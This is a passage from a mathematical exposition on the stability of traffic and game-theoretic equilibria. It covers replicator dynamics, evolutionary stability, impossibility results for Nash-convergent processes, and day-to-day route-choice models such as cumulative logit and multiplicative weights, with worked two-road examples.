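never changes. If travellers start without preferences, the ratio is 1, and the only equilibrium with that ratio has λ = 0.12. If their initial preferences make it 2, traffic settles at about λ = 0.087.

A small disturbance to travellers' preferences can thus shift the route shares permanently, but only by a little. Li and colleagues prove that a measure of the distance to each equilibrium never grows, provided travellers don't respond too strongly to each day's travel times. Each equilibrium in the range is then Lyapunov stable but not attracting, while the whole range is globally stable. Link flows are the same throughout the range, so they return to their equilibrium values after any disturbance.

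A planner can rely on this to predict how busy each link will be, but not how many people would lose their usual route if links 1 and 3 closed. Between six and nine of the ten travellers use at least one of those links, depending on λ.

### Local without global stability

Local stability does not imply global stability, because local stability concerns only paths that start near the equilibrium. In the car and bus example, all-bus and all-car are both locally stable, so neither can attract every path.

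Even a single equilibrium can be locally stable without being globally stable. Suppose paths turn around an equilibrium at a steady speed, and their distance d from it follows

dd/dt = −d(1 − d)(2 − d).

Paths that start less than 1 from the equilibrium spiral in to it, while paths that start more than 1 away approach a circle at distance 2 and go round forever. Someone who observed only paths near the equilibrium could not tell that paths farther out behave differently.

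Such a circle cannot occur on a line. If the equilibrium on the two roads is locally stable and is the only rest point, x moves towards it from nearby on both sides. x could move away from it further out only if f changed sign in between, but f would then be zero at some point there, giving another rest point. So in continuous time, local stability on the two roads does imply global stability.

Mathematicians have proved the converse for some other special cases. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a 1980 result by Zeeman for rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, played by people who imitate each other. The equilibrium at which people use all three options is locally stable exactly when it is globally stable, which happens when the product of the three winning payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* proves the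 converse for a model of population growth. Each proof depends on the particular equations, so we would need a new proof for a new model of traffic.

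## Does an equilibrium nobody wants to leave also attract?

Game theorists have worked out the connection between the deviation test and the two kinds of stability over time most fully for imitation.

### Imitation and the folk theorem

Suppose a large population chooses among several options. Let xᵢ be the share of people using option i, Fᵢ(x) the payoff of that option, and F̄(x) the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation is

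dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)).

Under the replicator equation, an option spreads if its payoff is above average and shrinks if its payoff is below average. Biologists use the equation to describe natural selection, but Hofbauer and Sigmund show that it also describes people who compare themselves with a randomly chosen person and, if that person is doing better, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. When payoffs are negative travel times, the equation is Jin's imitation rule for traffic.

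Four results about this equation are known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that none of the converses holds.

| Result | A case in which the converse fails |
|---|---|
| Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. | When everyone uses road 2, nobody can copy a driver on road 1, although road 1 is quicker. |
| Every strict equilibrium is locally stable. | In the continuum, the one-to-two split on the two roads is locally stable but not strict. |
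| If a path with every option in use converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. | The car always takes 20 minutes and the bus takes 20 − 10y, where y is the share of bus passengers. All-car is a Nash equilibrium, but with any passengers at all the bus is quicker and takes over. |
| Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. | The even split between car and bus in the earlier example is a Nash equilibrium but unstable. |

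A Lyapunov stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point that isn't one, all the options in use have the same payoff, so some unused option must have a higher payoff. Payoffs change continuously, so in some region around the rest point this option's payoff exceeds the average by at least some m > 0. If the option gains a few users, their share grows at a rate of at least m as long as the population stays in the region. A share can't grow exponentially forever, so the population must leave the region however few users the option had at first, which means the rest point isn't Lyapunov stable. The same argument proves the third result, because a path that converged to the rest point would eventually stay in the region.

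Let s be the option that everybody uses at a strict equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, every other option i has a payoff at least m below that of s, for some m > 0. Under the replicator equation, the ratio xᵢ/xₛ grows at the rate Fᵢ − Fₛ, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt). The population stays near the equilibrium because none of these ratios rises, and it converges to the equilibrium because they all tend to zero.

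Hofbauer and Sigmund add that the folk theorem holds for every imitation rule under which options with higher payoffs always grow faster than those with lower payoffs. So a strict equilibrium attracts at least all nearby states, but an equilibrium that passes only the weak form of the deviation test may not attract any other state.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors against random opponents, and a win scores 0.55, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a third of the population plays each option, every option scores (0.55 − 1)/3 = −0.15 on average and nobody gains by changing. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If nobody played rock, for example, everyone would prefer scissors to paper, but then rock would beat scissors. The same argument applies if paper or scissors is missing.

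Viossat (2007), in *The replicator dynamics does not lead to correlated equilibria*, gives a short proof that imitation leads away from this equilibrium. It uses the product P = x₁x₂x₃, which is largest at the even mixture, where it equals 1/27, and is zero when an option is missing. With these payoffs, the replicator equation gives

dP/dt = −0.675 P [(x₁ − 1/3)² + (x₂ − 1/3)² + (x₃ − 1/3)²].

P therefore decreases to zero on every path that starts with all three options in use, unless the path starts at the even mixture. A small deviation from the even mixture circles it once in about 14 units of time and almost triples on each lap. Eventually nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors, in a repeating cycle where each spell lasts longer than the one before.

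This happens because a strategy does better as more players use it. When rock becomes more common, rock players meet each other more often and draw, which is better than the average result of −0.15.

The same failure can occur without imitation. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if a few people at a time switch to the best reply to the current population, the shares converge to a triangular loop around the equilibrium. With these payoffs, the shares at each corner of the loop are 54, 30 and 16 per cent, and the options take turns having the largest share.

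### Groups of deviators

For a lone deviator, it makes no difference how deviators fare against one another. For a group it does, and in 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter test that takes this into account. Let u(p, q) be the expected payoff of strategy p against strategy q, where both may be mixed. A strategy p* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy p,

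u(p, p*) ≤ u(p*, p*), and, if these are equal, u(p, p) < u(p*, p).

The inequality on the left is the weak deviation test. The extra condition requires deviators who lose nothing by leaving to do worse against fellow deviators than p* does, so that a small group of them shrinks. Every strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors fails the extra condition. Rock earns −0.15 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. But against rock, rock earns 0 and the mixture earns −0.15, so a small group of rock players does better than the rest and grows. If a win were worth 1.5, the mixture would earn about 0.17 against rock, and the group would shrink.

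Hofbauer and Sigmund report that an evolutionarily stable strategy is always locally stable under the replicator equation, and globally stable if it uses every option. But an equilibrium can be globally stable without being evolutionarily stable. Suppose each loss in rock-paper-scissors subtracts 1 point, paper earns 0.5 for beating rock, and the other two wins earn 2 each. The product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses, so the equilibrium (14/27 rock, 8/27 paper and 5/27 scissors) is globally stable by Zeeman's 1980 result. Yet a group can invade by playing rock whenever the equilibrium strategy would play paper. Its members do as well as everyone else against the equilibrium population, and better than everyone else against members of the group.

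The two findings are compatible because Zeeman's result covers populations in which each person sticks to one option. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, when people may also use mixed strategies, evolutionary stability is exactly the condition that ensures the population's average strategy returns to the equilibrium.

Whether an equilibrium attracts also depends on whether people in different roles learn separately. The two identical roads from earlier take 20 minutes for one driver and 25 for two. If one large population supplies both drivers at random, an even split is evolutionarily stable, because the more popular road is slower. But if one driver always comes from village A and the other from village B, and people copy only their neighbours, the even split is unstable. Once slightly more than half of A's drivers take road 1, B's drivers do better on road 2. As they move there, road 1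 becomes even better for A's drivers, and the villages end up on different roads.

Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general rule that, in two-player games with separate populations, a rest point of the replicator equation is locally stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, meaning it passes the strict deviation test.

### Every order of moves

Evolutionary stability concerns the start of an invasion, when few players have deviated. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) considers the whole switch, until every player has deviated. Suppose the players change one by one from their equilibrium choices to some alternative. We add up what each player gains or loses at the moment of switching, and average this total over all possible orders of moves. The equilibrium is globally statically stable if the average is negative for every alternative, and weakly so if it is never positive.

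Milchtaich's first example is a game in which one player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Top–Left and Bottom–Right are both strict equilibria, but only Bottom–Right is globally statically stable. If the players move from Bottom–Right to Top–Left one at a time, the first to move loses 3 and the second gains 1, a total of −2. If they move from Top–Left to Bottom–Right, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3, a total of +2. So once one player has left Top–Left, the other gains more by following than the first would by returning.

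The order of moves does not affect these totals, but it can with other payoffs. If both equilibria gave 1 to the row player and 3 to the column player, the total for going from Bottom–Right to Top–Left would be +2 if the row player moved first and −2 if the column player did. The average would be zero, so both equilibria would be only weakly stable.

Adding up different players' gains requires a common scale. Economists usually treat payoffs as describing each person's own preferences, so they can't add one person's payoff to another's. Milchtaich acknowledges that the definition goes against this tradition. Minutes of travel are a natural common scale, although one driver may mind a lost minute more than another.

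Failing the global test doesn't make Top–Left unstable under imitation. In a large population that plays this game at random, the options that pay 3 spread when more than a quarter of people use them, and otherwise they die out. Both equilibria are locally stable, but one basin of attraction is three times as wide as the other. Milchtaich shows that in symmetric games with two options, an equilibrium that passes the global test is the risk-dominant one, whose option pays more against an opponent equally likely to choose either. That is also the equilibrium with the larger basin under the replicator equation. (If we allow mixed strategies and consider only alternatives close to the equilibrium, Top–Left passes too.)

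Static stability does not guarantee convergence under every process. In another of Milchtaich's games, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ and receive

−x₁² + 3x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2 − x₁x₂.

The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and it is both strict and globally statically stable. Player 1's best reply is 1.5x₂ and player 2's is −x₁. If they take turns to reply, starting from x₂ = 1, player 2's choices are 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and so on, and both players move ever further from equilibrium. If both instead adjust gradually in whichever direction raises their own payoff, they converge to the equilibrium. If player 2's payoff is changed to −x₂²/2, alternating replies do reach the equilibrium, because player 2 chooses zero and player 1 then does the same, but the equilibrium is no longer even weakly statically stable.

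### Why the tests tend to agree on congested roads

For a large population, Milchtaich replaces the separate moves with a gradual switch. Let X* be the equilibrium split of traffic, Y another split, and p the fraction of drivers who have changed from X* to Y. As p rises from 0 to 1, we compare the average travel time of drivers who follow Y with that of drivers who follow X*. The equilibrium is globally statically stable if, for every Y, following Y takes longer than following X* when averaged over the whole switch.

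Suppose drivers on the two roads gradually change from the equilibrium to an even split. When a fraction p has changed, road 1 takes 7.5p minutes longer than road 2. Drivers who have changed use road 1 half the time, while the others use it a third of the time, so those who have changed take 1.25p minutes longer on average. As p goes from 0 to 1, this difference averages 0.625 minutes. Beckmann's integral is higher at the even split than at the equilibrium by exactly this amount, and Milchtaich proves the same equality for every population game with a potential.

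Strictly monotone costs lead to the same conclusion without a potential. Wardrop's condition and strict monotonicity give, for every Y other than X*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(X*)(Yᵢ − Xᵢ*) ≥ 0
Σᵢ (Cᵢ(Y) − Cᵢ(X*))(Yᵢ − Xᵢ*) > 0,

and adding them gives

Σᵢ Cᵢ(Y)(Yᵢ − Xᵢ*) > 0.

So at any other split, a small group that followed the equilibrium proportions would have shorter trips than the average driver. At an even split on the two roads, for example, the group would average 20 minutes, compared with 21.25 for all drivers. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a state with this property globally evolutionarily stable. Each point in a gradual switch from X* to Y is a split of traffic, so following Y takes longer than following X* at every stage, and X* is globally statically stable. When everyone switches to road 1 on the three roads where drivers give way to each other unequally, following Y takes 18p minutes longer at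 each stage, or nine minutes longer on average.

This is why the tests tend to agree in simple routing. Congestion makes trips longer for any group that crowds onto a road, so the inequality that deters groups from leaving the equilibrium also helps bring traffic back to it. In rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 0.55, the monotonicity sum has the opposite sign for every pair of different states.

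The car and bus example lies between these cases. If travellers switch one by one from all-bus to the car, the first loses five minutes, the last gains five, and the losses and gains cancel over the whole switch. All-bus and all-car are therefore both weakly stable by Milchtaich's test, although the trip takes half as long when everyone takes the bus.

### When the only equilibrium dies out

In games without such structure, even a unique equilibrium may not attract. In a classic example from a 1964 paper by Lloyd Shapley, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first scores a point if the choices match, and the second scores a point if their choice comes next after the first player's, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

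Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player gives the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Suppose both players have mostly chosen 1. The second player switches to 2, and the first follows once the second has played 2 more often than 1. The second then moves on to 3, and so on around the circle. Each new run has to outweigh all the earlier choices, so the runs keep getting longer and the frequencies never settle.

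Viossat's 2007 paper gives a more extreme case by adding a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors that does slightly better than the even mixture. Suppose a win is worth 0.55, the fourth option earns −0.14 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, and the others earn −0.01 against it. Then everyone choosing the fourth option is the only equilibrium, and it is strict.

The equilibrium is locally stable by the folk theorem. But the shares of the original three options still spiral outwards until at least one of them is rare at any time. People who play these options then average at least about −0.11 against each other, which is better than the fourth option's −0.14. If one of the original three is rare enough at the start, the fourth option dies out even when 70 per cent of the population uses it. The population ends up cycling among the original three options, none of which is used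 in an equilibrium.

From other starting points, the fourth option takes over. A later paper, *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Viossat, 2014), presents games with a unique equilibrium where the options used in the equilibrium die out from almost all starting points, both under the replicator equation and when people switch to best replies.

Each of these examples concerns particular rules of adjustment. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell obtained a broader result for uncoupled processes, in which players know only their own payoffs. According to the summary in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), such processes can fail to reach the equilibrium even in games that have only one. Drivers who respond only to their own travel times are uncoupled. No uncoupled rule of this kind works in every game, so when these drivers do converge,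 it is because of the structure of congestion costs.

### An impossibility theorem

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction on what players know. They allowed any process in which the next state is a continuous, deterministic function of the current one, and which stays at a Nash equilibrium once there. They called such a process Nash convergent if there is a continuous function V that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that some games have no Nash convergent process.

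Their example is a two-player game with three choices each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. A Nash convergent process would carry the whole space of mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop, and V would keep paths from leaving the tube once they entered. The space could then shrink continuously into the tube. This is impossible because the tube has a hole through the middle of the loop and the space has none.

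The property that the theorem rules out requires more than reaching an equilibrium from every start. Milionis and colleagues describe a disc on which every point moves straight up, at a speed of 1 − x² − y², until it reaches the rim. Every path converges to a rest point on the rim, but a point that starts just inside the bottom of the rim crosses the whole disc before it stops at the top. No function V can fall along this path, because it would need the same value at both ends. A similar process for the game with the loop of equilibria reaches an equilibrium from every start but lacks Lyapunov stability, like the clock hand that goes all the way round before returning to twelve.

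The loop depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost all games have only isolated equilibria. For these games, Milionis and colleagues give a process that works. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing down as the players' possible gains from deviating shrink to zero. This is not a realistic model of behaviour, because the players would have to know the equilibrium in advance.

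Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, ask whether a process could work in all these games without such knowledge. They require that a computer can quickly compute the direction of motion at any point. For three families of convergent processes, they prove that meeting this requirement would have consequences most computer scientists consider very unlikely, such as a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. They conjecture that the same holds for every convergent process. They also show that the usual style of proof, which treats the process as a black box, probably can't settle the conjecture.

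Settling for an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than some small ε, doesn't avoid the problem. The 2023 paper proves that for some ε, a whole range of games, not just exceptional ones, has no convergent process. The result assumes that players stop changing strategy at every approximate equilibrium, as drivers do when they ignore small savings. In an earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found numerically that ε can be as large as about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

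A process that keeps jumping to random states until it reaches an approximate equilibrium will eventually find one, although this may take exponentially long.

### Where play ends instead

If players don't reach an equilibrium, we can still ask which choices they keep returning to. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) starts from a map of all the combinations of fixed choices. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player gains by making that change. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that no arrow leaves and in which every combination can be reached from every other by following arrows. The arrows are based on the same comparisons as the deviation test, but finding a sink equilibrium means following chains of deviations instead of stopping at the first.

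Shapley's game has nine combinations and one sink equilibrium. From (1, 1), the second player moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and after six moves they are back at (1, 1). The other three combinations lead into this cycle. The map therefore shows the cycling, which the mixed equilibrium does not. A computer can also find sink equilibria far more easily than Nash equilibria.

Biggar and Shames showed that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium. (An attractor here is a smallest set of states that draws in all nearby paths.) They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou later disproved this, and one of their counterexamples is a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

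The problem comes from what Biggar and Papadimitriou call local sources. A local source is a point of a sink equilibrium where players who consider only some of their options would all gain by switching to ones they aren't using. If two players switch at the same time, they can drift into mixtures of choices that can't be seen from the arrows, which show only one change at a time. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition on the two-by-two parts of a two-player game under which its sink equilibria determine the attractors. Potential games and zero-sum games satisfy this condition.

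In a routing game with a potential and no ties, each sink equilibrium is a single strict equilibrium, because profitable switching always ends. With three drivers on the two roads, there are three such equilibria, each with a different driver alone on road 1.

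## What changes when drivers adjust once a day?

The convergence proofs for Smith's rule and its relatives treat time as continuous. Li and colleagues point out that this implicitly lets drivers adjust in arbitrarily small steps. Drivers can then see the effect of each step before they take the next. Real commuters choose a route once a morning, before they know what the others have chosen. Too many can therefore switch to the quicker road on the same day and overshoot the equilibrium.

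### Overshooting

Suppose that the share x of drivers on road 1 changes from one day to the next according to

x(tomorrow) = x − k(45x − 15),

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. This is a daily version of the projection rule. For every minute by which road 1 is slower, a share k of all drivers moves to road 2. If y is the deviation x − 1/3, then

y(tomorrow) = (1 − 45k) y.

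| k | Tomorrow's deviation divided by today's | Drivers on road 1, starting from 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1,010, then 1,001, then 1,000 |
| 0.03 | −0.35 | 965, then 1,012, then 996 |
| 2/45 | −1 | 900, then 1,100, then 900 |
| 0.05 | −1.25 | 875, then 1,156, then 805 |

The deviation dies out if 1 − 45k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be below 2/45, or about 0.044. At exactly 2/45 the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not attracting, because the deviation changes sign every day and keeps its size. When k is 0.05, the deviation grows by a quarter each day. If 1,100 drivers start on road 1, all 3,000 are on road 2 after 11 days. The next day 2,250 of them move to road 1, and the day after that they all return. The share of drivers on road 1 then alternates between 0 and 0.75 forever, and the average trip takes 26.4 minutes instead of 20. A single extra driver on road 1 leads to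 the same cycle within about a month.

In continuous time, the corresponding rule is stable for every positive k, because only the sign of the eigenvalue matters. With daily steps, stability requires every eigenvalue of the map from today's state to tomorrow's to be less than 1 in magnitude, so a strong correction may make the rule unstable.

Beckmann's integral B no longer guarantees convergence either. The rule always moves traffic in the direction in which B falls, but a large enough step overshoots the minimum and ends at a higher value of B on the other side. Here B equals 15 + 22.5y², and with k at 0.05, its excess over the minimum of 15 grows by 56 per cent a day.

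Smith's rule also has a limit on k. Near the equilibrium, tomorrow's deviation is 1 − 15k times today's if road 1 has too many drivers and 1 − 30k times today's if it has too few. If drivers overshoot in both directions, the deviation after two days is (15k − 1)(30k − 1) times its original size, so it shrinks if k is below 0.1. The earlier examples used k = 0.01, so their drivers would also have reached the equilibrium with daily steps.

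### Drivers who average past travel times

One way to avoid overreacting is to judge a road by more than yesterday's trip. In 1984 Joel Horowitz studied a network of two links on which drivers value each route by a weighted average of past travel times. In the simpler version that Li and colleagues describe, the remembered time Sᵢ of route i follows

Sᵢ(t) = (1 − η) Sᵢ(t − 1) + η Cᵢ(t − 1),

where Cᵢ(t − 1) is yesterday's travel time and η is the weight on new experience. With logit choice, the share of drivers on route i is then proportional to e^(−rSᵢ). Unlike the drivers in Dumett and Cominetti's model, these drivers learn the times on all routes, including those they didn't take.

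If the remembered times settle, they must equal the actual times, so the rest point is a stochastic user equilibrium. Horowitz let the weight change from day to day and proved global stability on two links if the weights eventually become small enough and their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, drivers might stop learning before traffic had settled.

For a constant weight, we can calculate the limit on the two roads. Let W be the remembered time of road 1 minus that of road 2, so that x = 1/(1 + e^(rW)) and

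W(tomorrow) = (1 − η) W + η(45x − 15).

Near the rest point, a small increase in W lowers x by r x(1 − x) times as much. Tomorrow's deviation in W is therefore 1 − η(1 + 45 r x(1 − x)) times today's, and stability requires

η < 2/(1 + 45 r x(1 − x)).

| r per minute | Drivers on road 1 at the stochastic user equilibrium | Largest stable weight on yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,237 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1,042 | 0.18 |
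| 10 | 1,005 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) study two routes whose travel times are straight-line functions of traffic. They prove that, for a class of rules that includes this one, if a rest point is locally attracting, traffic converges to it from every starting split that has drivers on both routes. Convergence on the two roads is therefore global below these limits.

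The table also shows that as r grows and choice becomes sharper, the admissible weight on new experience shrinks to zero, while the stochastic user equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium. Li and colleagues credit this observation to a 2003 paper by Watling and Hazelton. So we can't prove that the Wardrop equilibrium is stable by letting perception errors vanish.

Horowitz had already found that his argument fails when drivers make no errors. Suppose every driver takes whichever of the two roads has the lower average time over all previous days. Each day all 3,000 drivers then take the same road as one another, road 1 about one day in three and road 2 otherwise. The average times on the two roads become equal, and road 1 carries a third of all trips in the long run, but traffic is not at the equilibrium on any day.

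Cantarella and Cascetta extended the analysis to general networks in 1995, with a constant weight. They added a probability α that a driver considers changing route on a given day, and showed that a small enough α or η guarantees global stability. If drivers on the two roads rely entirely on yesterday's times but only a fraction α of them reconsider, the limit on α is the same as the limit on η above. When r is 1, the fraction reconsidering each day must be below 18 per cent. Habit therefore helps traffic to settle, although route choices would never change if no driver reconsidered.

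Watling (1999), in *Stability of the stochastic equilibrium assignment problem*, treated general networks in which one road's traffic may affect another's travel time asymmetrically. He gave a sufficient condition for stability, another for instability, and a method for estimating basins of attraction when there are several equilibria. He also warned that researchers often confuse stability in discrete time with stability in continuous time. According to *Global stability of day-to-day dynamics for schedule-based Markovian transit assignment*, most later work on stochastic user equilibrium nevertheless used continuous time for mathematical convenience.

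### Drivers who add up past travel times

Li and colleagues change one thing in the averaging model. In their "cumulative logit" model, drivers add each day's travel time to a running total:

Sᵢ(t) = Sᵢ(t − 1) + h(t) Cᵢ(t − 1)

share of route i on day t = e^(−rSᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ e^(−rSⱼ(t)).

The sum in the second line covers all routes between the same two places. The step h(t) is the weight on the latest trip. If it is always 1, drivers add up all the times. The initial totals S(0) represent any preferences drivers have before the first day.

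Take the two roads with r at 0.1, a step of 1 and no initial preferences.

| Day | Road 1's total minus road 2's (minutes) | Drivers on road 1 | Road 1's time minus road 2's that day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 962 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 6.94 | 1,000 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 6.93 | 1,000 | 0 |

Traffic reaches the Wardrop equilibrium even though drivers still use the same error-prone rule. With averaging and the same r, traffic would settle with 1,237 drivers on road 1, and that road would permanently be about three and a half minutes slower.

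The difference lies in what drivers remember once the roads take equally long. Averages converge to the current times, so the remembered difference vanishes and logit choice would send half the drivers to each road. Totals keep the difference that built up on the way. It stops changing when the roads become equally quick, and for any two routes in use at the equilibrium it is

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = (1/r) ln(xⱼ/xᵢ).

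On the two roads this is (ln 2)/0.1, or 6.93 minutes, the difference at which drivers choose road 2 twice as often as road 1.

Li and colleagues answer Harsanyi's instability problem with the cumulative model, in which the options are equally good today but drivers value them differently because of their history. A driver who deviates still loses nothing, so the equilibrium is no stricter than before. But if many drivers drifted towards road 1, it would become slower, its cumulative travel time would grow faster, and drivers would return to the old proportions.

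The answer depends on drivers having a long memory, since their preference for road 2 comes entirely from the first few days. If drivers forget 1 per cent of their accumulated totals each day, the model becomes the averaging model with a weight of 0.01 and r equal to 10. Traffic then settles with 1,005 drivers on road 1, which is four seconds slower than road 2. A little forgetting moves the rest point only slightly, but the travel times are no longer exactly equal.

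Running totals also let drivers abandon bad routes completely. Suppose we add the third road, which always takes 21 minutes. Once the other two take 20, the third road's total gets worse relative to theirs by another minute every day, and with r at 0.1 its traffic shrinks by nearly 10 per cent a day. Under averaging, the remembered disadvantage would never exceed a few minutes, so some drivers would always use the third road.

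### How large the steps may be

Li and colleagues prove that traffic converges to a Wardrop equilibrium from any finite initial totals if one of two conditions holds:

- The steps h(t) go to zero, but their sum is infinite.
- The step is a constant h, and rh < 1/(2L).

Here L measures how strongly route times respond to changes in route shares. The theorem also assumes that travel times change smoothly with traffic, that costs are monotone, and that roads don't affect each other too unequally. The three roads where drivers give way to one another meet these requirements. Their L is 36, so the limit on rh is 1/72.

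The first condition lets drivers adjust less as the days pass, as long as their steps don't shrink too quickly. Steps of 1/t or 1/√t work, but steps of 1/t² don't, because they add up to only about 1.64. With steps of 1/t², if r is 0.01 and drivers start evenly split between the two roads, the totals never differ by more than 12.3 minutes. More than 1,400 drivers would then stay on road 1 permanently, even though road 2 is much quicker.

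The proof measures how far traffic is from an equilibrium x* by

D = Σᵢ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ),

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero when the two splits are equal and positive otherwise. To see why it tends to fall, consider a single pair of towns. For a small step, the logit formula gives

change in D ≈ −rh(A − A*) + ½(rh)² × (variance of travel times among drivers),

where A is today's average trip time and A* is what the average would be today for a small group that used the routes in the equilibrium proportions. Monotone costs ensure that A* is never above A, so the first term pulls traffic towards the equilibrium. The second term is the overshoot, and it depends on the square of the step, so small steps make it negligible.

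Li and colleagues bound the overshoot for any network that meets their assumptions and obtain

D(t + 1) ≤ D(t) − ½(1 − 2rhL) |x(t + 1) − x(t)|².

If rh is below 1/(2L), the bracket is positive and D never grows. Since D can't fall below zero, the daily changes in the shares must shrink to zero. The remaining step is to show that traffic comes arbitrarily close to some Wardrop equilibrium at certain times. The distance to that equilibrium never grows, so once traffic is close it stays close, and the whole path converges.

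In the running example L is 30, because the time on road 1 rises by 30 minutes as its share goes from 0 to 1, so the theorem guarantees global convergence if rh is below 1/60. Linearisation gives a much higher limit for local stability. Near the equilibrium, tomorrow's deviation is 1 − 10rh times today's, so the equilibrium is locally stable if rh is below 0.2. The formula for D gives the same limit, since A − A* is 45y² and the variance is x(1 − x)(45y)², so the two terms cancel near the equilibrium when rh is 0.2.

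For these two roads, the higher limit also applies to distant starting points. The theorem of Bielawski and colleagues covers drivers who forget nothing, so local stability again implies convergence from every split with both roads in use. The general theorem gives a limit 12 times lower here because it must hold for every network with the same L. Even at the higher limit, drivers are fairly hesitant. If rh is 0.2, one day on which road 1 is a minute slower raises an undecided driver's probability of taking road 2 from 50 to 55 per cent.

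### Simulated runs

Li and colleagues tested the limits on their network with ten travellers and four links, where travel times rise with the fourth power of traffic. They measured the remaining error by the relative gap, the fraction of total travel time that travellers could save by taking the quickest routes at current travel times. They aimed for a gap of one billionth.

With a constant step of 1, the process converged faster as r rose from 0.25 to 1, taking fewer than 30 days at r = 1. At r = 2.5 it did not converge. With steps of 1/(t + 1), it converged even at r = 10, 20 and 40, as the first condition implies. When the steps grew over time, even slowly, the process diverged.

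The limit is different for each network. Li and colleagues tested a model of the city of Sioux Falls, with 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs, using r = 2.5 and 2,000 random sets of initial preferences. The relative gap shrank in much the same way in all the runs. Travellers could choose from 1,238 routes, of which 770 can carry traffic at a Wardrop equilibrium, and every run ended with travellers using those 770. Li and colleagues haven't proved that this always happens.

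Travellers needn't be alike either. In another run on the small network, four equal groups had r values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The least sensitive group spread almost evenly over the four routes, while the most sensitive abandoned two of them, but the traffic on every link was the same as when all travellers were identical.

Li and colleagues also asked whether averaging could reach the Wardrop equilibrium if the sensitivity r increased over time. A running total is the average multiplied by the number of days, so averaging with a weight of 1/(t + 1) and a sensitivity that grows in proportion to t + 1 is equivalent to the cumulative model. This version converged in under a month. When they changed the exponents in these formulas from 1 to 0.99 or 1.01, none of the four altered versions came close to the equilibrium within 100,000 days (274 years).

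Li and colleagues don't know why the slowdown is so severe, but the two-road example suggests a reason. With the original exponents, the growth of r exactly offsets the fading of old experience. With any others, the effective difference between the remembered times shrinks or grows by a tiny fraction each day, and the roads must keep taking slightly different times to compensate. The error therefore fades roughly in inverse proportion to the number of days, instead of by a fixed percentage per day. This matters for computing an equilibrium precisely, but less for commuters. If the weight is 1/(t + 1)^0.99 and r is 0.1 times t + 1, road 1 is slower by less than a thousandth of a second after 100,000 days.

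### Cycles and chaos

With a constant step, the cumulative model is the same as multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. The algorithm multiplies each option's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that option's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 1 − ε = e^(−rh), the probabilities are the logit shares computed from running totals of cost.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that this algorithm can fail even with two drivers and two identical roads. For a large enough ε, infinitely many starting points lead to a two-day cycle, much as when everyone follows yesterday's quicker road. With two different roads, they found cycles of every length and irregular paths that never settle into a cycle.

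They also found that a slightly different algorithm, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, converges in every congestion game with finitely many players, as long as ε is small enough to keep this factor positive. This condition limits the size of the steps. On the two roads, a trip can take up to 40 minutes, so ε must be below 1/40. In the continuum version, at least half of any small deviation then remains the next day, so traffic doesn't overshoot.

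Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed multiplicative weights for a continuum of drivers. In the notation of the running example, their rule is

x(tomorrow) = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − 1/3))), where a = 45rh.

They showed that an equilibrium with a share b of drivers on the first road becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). For b = 1/3 this threshold is 9, which gives the limit of 0.2 again.

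| rh | Drivers on road 1 in the long run | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 minutes |
| 0.15 | 1,000, after overshooting | 20 minutes |
| 0.25 | 1,784 and 216 on alternate days | 23.1 minutes |
| 0.45 | 2,826, then almost none, then 174, for some starting points | 28.4 minutes |

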